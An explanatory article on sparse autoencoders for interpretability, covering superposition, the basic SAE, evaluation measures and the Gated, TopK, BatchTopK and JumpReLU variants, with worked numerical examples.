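# Sparse autoencoders for extracting interpretable features from single layers of neural networks

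## Why single neurons in a layer are hard to interpret

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts a person can describe. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. It became popular for language models in 2023, after researchers were disappointed to find that individual neurons often do not have one meaning each.

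A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. A neuron computes one entry of the new list. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron with a high activation "fires". Training sets the weights through many small corrections that make the network's outputs less wrong, so nobody chooses what a given neuron responds to.

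Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Nearly all of them are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. One part of a layer, attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a set of neurons that processes one token at a time. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer for one input position, either the residual stream at that layer or the output of the MLP neurons. A list of 512 numbers can also be seen as an arrow in 512-dimensional space, which is why researchers in this field often refer to directions and angles.

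At the end of "The capital of France is", the activation vector presumably encodes that the text is English, that the country is France and that a city should follow. Interpretability researchers call each of these properties a feature, and would like to find and label the part of the vector that carries it. The term is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this includes arbitrary combinations like "cat plus car". They then considered any property that humans understand, but this excludes properties that a network has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

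### Neurons with several meanings

In an MLP, neurons are the obvious place to look for features, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that align with neurons. The residual stream has no such bias toward its coordinates. In principle, one could rotate the stream and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself.

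Some neurons do respond to a single understandable feature. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (*Zoom In*, 2020) found neurons that fire for curves at one particular angle, and understood them well enough to rebuild the detector by setting the weights manually. But neuron 4e:55 in the same network fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it is not detecting a subtle shared property such as shininess or roundness.

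A neuron like this, which responds to several apparently unrelated things, is polysemantic. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Its activation alone does not reveal which of the four was present. Olah and colleagues point out that polysemanticity also makes weights harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships. Elhage and colleagues thought that cleanly interpretable neurons were rare in large language models, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

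### Two assumptions about how a layer stores features

If neurons are the wrong units, something has to replace them, and SAEs start from two assumptions about what that is.

One is that features are directions, and that they add up. Suppose feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$. Then the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is roughly

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + f_3\mathbf{d}_3 + \dots$$

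where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one coordinate. The features themselves can be as complicated as you like: a network may need many layers of non-linear work to detect sarcasm. Only the last step, from the strengths to the vector, is a plain sum.

The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen", which suggests that royalty and gender are separate directions. The architecture also gives a reason to expect this. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated way would require extra layers.

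The other assumption is sparsity, which means that only a few of the features a layer can represent are present at once. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. Sparsity is more a fact about the world than about networks, but it greatly affects how many features a layer can hold.

### Superposition in a toy model

A 512-dimensional layer has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so it can represent at most 512 features as directions that don't interfere with each other. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

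Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on data they had made up. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number counts as one feature by definition. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then restore it:

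$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the smaller space. The transposed matrix reconstructs the features, and $b$ is an adjustable offset for each one. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

In the simplest demonstration, a network represents five features in two dimensions. When all five are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

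The opposite pairs show how a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$. If only the first is present, at full strength, the stored number is 1. The readout for the first feature is then 1, and the readout for the second is $-1$, which the ReLU turns into 0. Both results are correct, and by symmetry the same is true when only the second feature is present. The scheme fails only when both are present. At equal strength they cancel, and both are lost. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of ten, both occur together in one input out of a hundred.

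For the same network without the ReLU, the loss comes down to two competing terms:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The second grows whenever two directions overlap, and Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The purely linear network gains nothing from storing more than $m$ features. The ReLU changes the second sum because, when only one feature is present, any overlap that pushes the other readouts below zero adds no error. Sparsity makes such inputs common. With five features at 90% sparsity, four out of five non-empty inputs contain just one feature.

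Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 leaks about 0.31 into the readout of each neighbour. The network learns a slightly negative offset that cuts off these small signals, and it lengthens the directions a little to compensate. The network switches abruptly between arrangements. In a version of the experiment with two features and one dimension, the second feature is either ignored, stored alone or stored in superposition, with sharp borders between these outcomes as sparsity and importance vary.

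Leakage is a much smaller problem in high dimensions than in two, because two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every pair must have a cosine between -0.1 and 0.1 (0 is a right angle), a standard bound for random vectors guarantees room for about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and nearly 800 million in 8,192.

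A layer can use far fewer features than the hundreds of millions that fit geometrically, because the small leaks between features add up when many are present together and obscure the signal. Elhage and colleagues borrow a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Under this limit, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions if sparsity is fixed. The limit is higher for rarer features, rising nearly sevenfold if each is present in one input out of a thousand instead of one out of a hundred.

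Overlap makes it ambiguous which features are present. In the pentagon, the arrow to one corner equals about 1.62 times the sum of the arrows to its two neighbours, so the same vector could come from one feature or from two. Once there are more directions than dimensions, the vector alone is not enough to tell which. The sparsity assumption can resolve the ambiguity by favouring the explanation with fewer features.

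The made-up data mostly treat features as independent, but in real text many features occur together. Elhage and colleagues also tried correlated features, and found that the network places them at right angles if it can and side by side if it cannot. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the standard picture is incomplete for correlated features. They used the same kind of network with real word statistics, where each feature is the presence or absence of one of 10,000 common words in a stretch of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, related words clustered together. The clustering weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. Overlap within a cluster helps the network reconstruct its input. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and this contribution is usually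 correct because the two words tend to occur together. The twelve months formed a ring, a shape that no single direction captures. If language models do the same, their feature directions will also cluster, and will be much less evenly spread than the corners of a pentagon.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what makes a neuron fire, and superposition is one of several explanations for it.

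The simplest alternative explanation is that the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes. If one neuron computes the sum of two features and another computes their difference, both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough to represent each feature separately. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features without adding more directions.

Bricken and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which a neuron lowers a model's loss by responding to more than one feature. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its input contains one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of about 0.82. If the neuron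 fires for the first two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.69. The group had tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

So a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Olah and colleagues found probably the most suggestive case in a real network, InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which looks for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing is hard to explain as a failure to tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are more specific and therefore rarer,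 as their toy model predicts. They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the toy model's pentagons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is ample evidence that networks store features in superposition. The evidence is still mostly indirect, since no one has a list of a large model's true features to check against.

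### Sparse coding before 2023

Sparse coding, the technique used to undo superposition, predates research on superposition in neural networks. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a learned set of patterns, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. The model learned short edges at various angles, much like the stimuli that activate cells in the primary visual cortex. In work published in 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings that had one fixed vector per word. They rewrote each vector as a sum of at most five out of about 2,000 learned "atoms". The sum for "tie" separated the word's meanings, such as the piece of clothing and the drawn match, and so resolved polysemanticity in the original sense of the term.

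In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied sparse coding to the activation vectors of a transformer and called the resulting directions transformer factors. Some distinguished senses of a word, while others, more typical of higher layers, responded to patterns across a sentence. When Elhage and colleagues published their toy model the following year, they said that one way to deal with superposition was to search for the directions in an already trained network, but warned that this would be a massive engineering problem. Three months later Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on a very simple method. They built artificial activations from known features, trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer and a sparsity penalty to reconstruct them, and recovered the original features. They described their observations on a small language model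 as incomplete. Bricken and colleagues also tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms, but settled on a similar autoencoder for their 2023 study.

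## How a sparse autoencoder splits one activation vector into features

In the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues settled on in 2023, an encoder turns one activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector. Each number in the list is the activation of one latent, a unit of the SAE. Many papers call the latents themselves features, but it helps to keep the terms separate because a latent is a known part of the SAE, while the feature it stands for is an interpretation that may be wrong.

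### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries and an SAE with $M$ latents, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row of weights per latent. Multiplying that row by the vector gives a single number, which is large when the vector points along the row. The offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shifts this number up or down for each latent separately, and the result is the latent's pre-activation. The ReLU then sets negative pre-activations to zero. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ lies roughly at the centre of the layer's activation vectors. The encoder subtracts it at the start, and the decoder adds it back at the end:

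$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. The reconstruction is the same sum of directions that the superposition hypothesis assumes, except that training has to find both the directions and their strengths.

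Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Training minimizes the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction, plus a coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations. The second term, known as the L1 penalty, encourages sparsity by pushing most of the activations to zero. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by hand, and a larger value makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

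An SAE needs the sparsity penalty because it could otherwise reconstruct its inputs without separating any features, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. For example, if there are twice as many latents as dimensions, half of them could copy the positive part of each coordinate and the other half the negative part. The reconstruction would be perfect, but researchers would learn nothing about the layer.

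Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps. A tiny change to a weight almost always leaves it the same, so its gradient is almost always zero and can't guide training. The L1 penalty limits the sum of the activations instead, which does have a slope. It is a reasonable stand-in because the easiest way to keep the sum small is often to switch latents off.

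An SAE can lower the sparsity penalty without making its activations any sparser. If it halves every activation and doubles the length of every decoder direction, the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty falls by half. Most early SAEs prevent this by forcing every decoder direction to have length one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so rescaling doesn't change the penalty. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The widest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

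### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a layer with only two dimensions and a dictionary of three directions, each of length one and 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = (-0.5,\;0.866), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.5,\;-0.866)$$

If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and all offsets are zero, each pre-activation is the dot product of the input with one direction.

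| Input | Pre-activations | Code after the ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\mathbf{d}_1 = (2,\,0)$ | $2,\ -1,\ -1$ | $(2,\,0,\,0)$ | $(2,\,0)$ |
| $2\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 = (1.5,\,0.866)$ | $1.5,\ 0,\ -1.5$ | $(1.5,\,0,\,0)$ | $(1.5,\,0)$ |

The autoencoder works when only one feature is present. The other two directions overlap negatively with $\mathbf{d}_1$, so the ReLU sets their readings to zero, as it did for the opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition.

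With two features present, the SAE misses one of them. The second feature contributes 1 to its own readout, but the first feature contributes $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$, so the readout is 0. The second feature also contributes $-0.5$ to the first feature's readout, lowering it from 2 to 1.5. The dictionary can rebuild the input exactly using only two latents, with the code $(2, 1, 0)$, but the encoder doesn't produce that code.

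A trained encoder doesn't have to copy the decoder, so it could do somewhat better. With the row $(1,\,0.577)$ for the first latent and $(0,\,1.155)$ for the second, the code for $2\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2$ is $(2, 1, 0)$. But for the mirror-image input $2\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_3$, the first latent is 1 when it should again be 2. The row $(1.333,\,0)$ gives 2 for both of these mixtures, but 2.67 for $2\mathbf{d}_1$ alone. No single row is right for every input, because it would have to be perpendicular to both $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ to be unaffected by them, and in two dimensions only a row of zeros is.

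Older sparse coding methods avoid this by working in several steps. One of them, orthogonal matching pursuit, first picks the direction that best matches the input, which is $\mathbf{d}_1$ with a score of 1.5. It subtracts $1.5\,\mathbf{d}_1$, leaving $(0,\,0.866)$, and compares this remainder with the dictionary. Now $\mathbf{d}_2$ scores 0.75 and the other two score zero or less, so it adds $\mathbf{d}_2$ and refits both strengths together, which gives $(2, 1, 0)$. The algorithm could detect the second feature only after subtracting the first, and an SAE encoder can't do this because it computes all the strengths in a single pass.

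Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the encoder as a weak algorithm for finding sparse codes. Finding the best possible code is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large dictionaries, and theirs had over a hundred thousand directions. For a practical upper bound, they replaced the trained encoders with gradient pursuit, a faster relative of orthogonal matching pursuit, and used it to search the trained dictionaries for codes. They were surprised to find better codes with 10 active latents in the dictionary of an SAE that had used about 100 latents per input than in that of an SAE trained to use 10. A very sparse SAE can therefore have a worse dictionary as well as a limited encoder.

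Bricken and colleagues defended the weak encoder by arguing that it resembles a neuron in the network under study, which also computes only one weighted sum. If finding a feature requires an iterative search, the network probably can't use that feature either. This argument is sensible but not conclusive, since a real network has many neurons per layer and several layers in which to separate mixed features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat the issue as an important open question.

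### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Researchers usually describe a trained SAE with one number for sparsity and one or two for reconstruction. The sparsity measure is L0, the average number of active latents per activation vector:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

In the two-dimensional example, the SAE's L0 averages 1 over the two inputs, while the true codes would average 1.5. A low L0 can therefore mean either that an SAE has found a compact description or that it has missed active features.

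Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of a trivial SAE that always outputs the average activation vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}$$

The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. This percentage alone isn't enough to tell whether the unexplained part affects the model's output, because a small component of the vector could influence the next token more than a large one.

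Loss recovered is a more direct test. Researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace the true activation vector at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the later layers continue from there. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token. The comparison uses two reference points, the loss of the untouched model and the loss when zeros replace the activation vector:

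$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{loss}_{\text{original}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}} - \text{loss}_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

High scores on this measure can be misleading. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report an SAE on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, that recovers 97.14% of the loss. Yet the loss rose from 2.54 to 3.03, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell from about 7.9% to 4.8%. The score is high because the measure compares the SAE with zeroing the residual stream, which gives a loss of 19.59. Spreading probability evenly over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, or 42% recovered on this scale.

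The scores aren't comparable between locations either. On the MLP output at layer 13 of the same model, one SAE recovered only 71%, but it raised the loss by just 0.013. Replacing that output with zeros raises the loss only slightly, so there was little to recover.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a more meaningful measure, the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the original model running on the SAE's reconstructions. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

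Many recent papers skip the normalisation and report the plain increase in loss, often called delta LM loss. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both this and explained variance for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Averaged over layers, raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The extra latents evidently captured a small part of the activation that later layers relied on.

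A better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction does not always mean a better SAE. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent but reveal no structure. The comparisons between variants below mostly rest on this trade-off, so they show which SAE compresses activations best and are only indirect evidence of which one finds the model's own features.

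### Shrinkage and the Gated SAE

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has a decoder direction of length one, and the input lies along it with strength 2. The SAE chooses an activation $a$ to minimise

$$(2 - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best activation is 1.8 instead of the correct value, 2. The total loss at 1.8 is 0.76 (0.04 in reconstruction error plus 0.72 in penalty), compared with 0.80 at 2.

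The penalty subtracts 0.2 regardless of a feature's strength. A feature with strength 0.5 loses 40% of its size, and anything below 0.2 becomes zero. The penalty is meant to remove weak activations. Shrinking strong ones has no benefit, because a latent reduced from 2 to 1.8 is still active.

An obvious way to correct the shrinkage is to scale the activations back up after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on a one-layer language model by freezing the directions of a standard SAE and learning a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the performance gap between the standard SAE and their own method remained. The sparsity penalty had apparently also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

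Their method, the Gated SAE, splits the encoder's work in two. A gate determines whether a latent is active, and a separate calculation determines how strongly:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

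The bracket equals 1 for each latent whose gate value is positive and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To save parameters, each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a rescaled copy of the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values, so it no longer reduces the strengths.

This creates a training problem, because a gate that is either open or shut has no slope. The reconstruction error therefore can't be used to improve the gate weights, and the penalty alone would shut every gate. A third loss term fixes this by measuring how well the positive gate values reconstruct the input by themselves through a frozen copy of the decoder. Running the decoder twice adds up to 50% to the compute for each training step. In practice the slowdown is often smaller, because much of the time goes into generating the language model's activations.

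The group gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, a standard SAE needed an L0 of 27.8 to recover 97.15% of the loss, while a Gated SAE needed 12.3 to recover 97.14%. The standard SAE's reconstructions were about 12% too small overall, compared with 0.3% for the Gated SAE's. The group concedes that deleting the many barely active latents that standard SAEs tend to have may be an easy way to close part of the L0 gap. In a blind test, human raters found the Gated latents slightly easier to interpret, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

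Those barely active latents come from a weakness of the ReLU that is unrelated to the L1 penalty. Because features overlap, a latent's reading is noisy even when its feature is absent. In an example from the same paper, the reading has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with a threshold of 0 then fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to 16% and still detects the feature in 98% of the inputs that have it, but the ReLU subtracts the threshold from its output, so a typical reading of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output would correct the average but turn a reading of 1.5 into 1 and a reading of 2.5 into 3. A Gated SAE can set readings below 1 to zero and leave higher readings unchanged.

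### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues removed the L1 penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE, which revives an idea from 2013, computes all the pre-activations and keeps only the $k$ largest:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$$

Because this method doesn't penalize the size of activations, it doesn't shrink them. Researchers can also choose the L0 directly by setting $k$, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ to find one with the L0 they want.

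On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents degraded the model's predictions less at a given L0 than SAEs with the other activation functions the group tried. Their reconstruction error was clearly lower than that of ReLU SAEs and about the same as that of Gated SAEs. The advantage over ReLU SAEs grew with dictionary width.

One drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma in a routine sentence or an informative name. Another is that the latents depend on each other, because even a latent with a large value is set to zero if $k$ others have higher ones. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports using an SAE to classify text from the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The SAE was trained with $k = 64$, and the TopK function was then replaced with a threshold so that each latent's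 activation could be computed on its own.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened TopK's requirement that every activation vector get exactly $k$ latents. For a training batch of $B$ vectors, their method keeps the $k \times B$ largest pre-activations across the whole batch. Suppose $k = 2$ and the batch has two vectors, one with pre-activations 9, 1 and 0.5 and the other with 8, 7 and 6. TopK keeps 9 and 1 from the first and 8 and 7 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 6, so the first vector gets one latent and the second gets three, which still averages two per vector.

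A latent's activation now depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch, which would make no sense when someone wants to analyse a single sentence. After training, researchers therefore switch to a fixed threshold $\theta$, which they estimate from the cut-offs seen during training:

$$f_i = \pi_i \;\text{ if }\; \pi_i > \theta, \qquad f_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$. The drawback is that L0 is exact only on average during training and may drift on text unlike the training data. Bussmann and colleagues report consistently better reconstructions than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with the same average number of active latents.

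### JumpReLU SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, had meanwhile found a way to train the threshold directly, and to give each latent its own. Their activation function is the JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

$H$ is a step function, equal to 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. A Gated SAE with shared weights is mathematically the same thing, so the real novelty lies in the loss, which penalises the number of active latents itself:

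$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

In the single-latent example, keeping a feature of strength $s$ now adds a fixed $\lambda$ to the loss, while dropping it adds $s^2$ in reconstruction error. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the two are equal at $s = \sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. The autoencoder drops features weaker than that and leaves a feature of strength 2 at 2.

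The count of active latents has no usable slope, which is why earlier SAEs settled for the L1 penalty. The way around this is to look at the average loss over many inputs. On a single input, nudging the threshold usually changes nothing. Over a large dataset, however, a few pre-activations always lie right at the threshold, and a small increase pushes them below it. Each one that drops out saves $\lambda$ and makes the reconstruction worse by some amount. The slope of the average loss is therefore

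$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

where $I_i = 2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$ is the reconstruction cost of losing the latent and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. If borderline activations are worth more than $\lambda$, training lowers the threshold, and if they are worth less, it raises it.

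No pre-activation in a finite batch lies exactly at the threshold, so the method counts those inside a narrow window around it. If the window is too narrow, the estimate is noisy because few examples fall inside, and if it is too wide, it includes values that aren't really borderline. The group used a width of 0.001, after rescaling the activation vectors to have a mean squared length of one. The sparsity penalty contributes no gradient to the other weights, which are trained only for reconstruction, as in a TopK SAE.

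The comparison covered the residual stream after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs. They were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. They also take less compute to train, because they don't need the second decoder pass that Gated SAEs use or the search for the largest values that TopK SAEs use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the result "a mild improvement", which seems fair. In the later BatchTopK experiments, JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well.

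One cost is a small group of latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret. TopK SAEs have them too, while Gated SAEs have fewer. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but because they fire so often they turn up in a lot of codes. It is possible that they account for some of the better reconstruction, in which case getting rid of them would give back part of the gain. The method also needs a starting value for the thresholds and a window width. And in its basic form it brings back the search for a suitable $\lambda$, although the same training trick works with a penalty on the distance from a chosen L0:

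$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

### What recent releases use

No variant has replaced all the others. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK, while Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, from the same year, relies mainly on JumpReLU. In 2026, He and colleagues also chose JumpReLU for their SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with a target L0 of 80 or 160 for the 1.7B model. They cite its slightly better trade-off and its ability to vary the number of active latents between tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how long features stay active over a text, uses BatchTopK throughout. The survey by Shu and colleagues lists 13 variants. Others change the dictionary more than the activation function, such as Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

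Once trained, the popular versions work in similar ways. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both compute one weighted sum per latent and compare it with a threshold. BatchTopK uses the same threshold for all latents, while JumpReLU sets one for each. TopK differs only in that its threshold varies from token to token. All three encode the input in a single pass. In the two-dimensional example, the lost feature has a pre-activation of exactly zero, so it cannot pass any positive threshold. TopK with $k = 2$ would select it but still record a strength of zero.

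## Training a dictionary on a chosen layer

Researchers first choose a single place in the language model from which to take activation vectors. They then run text through the frozen model, save the vectors from that place, and train the SAE on them alone. The place determines which features the SAE can find, while later choices mostly affect how many it does find and how much compute that takes.

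### Choosing the site

Within a layer, most researchers train the dictionary on the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output. The MLP and attention outputs contain only what that layer adds to the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues instead used the activations of the MLP neurons, because these were the part of their one-layer transformer that they had no other way to analyse.

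Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons for training on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. First, the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so the SAE takes less compute to train. In the one-layer transformer, the stream had 128 dimensions and the MLP had 512 neurons. Second, using the residual stream may reduce cross-layer superposition, where several layers each write part of the same feature. An SAE trained on one layer's MLP would then capture only part of the feature, but the residual stream contains the sum of the parts written so far.

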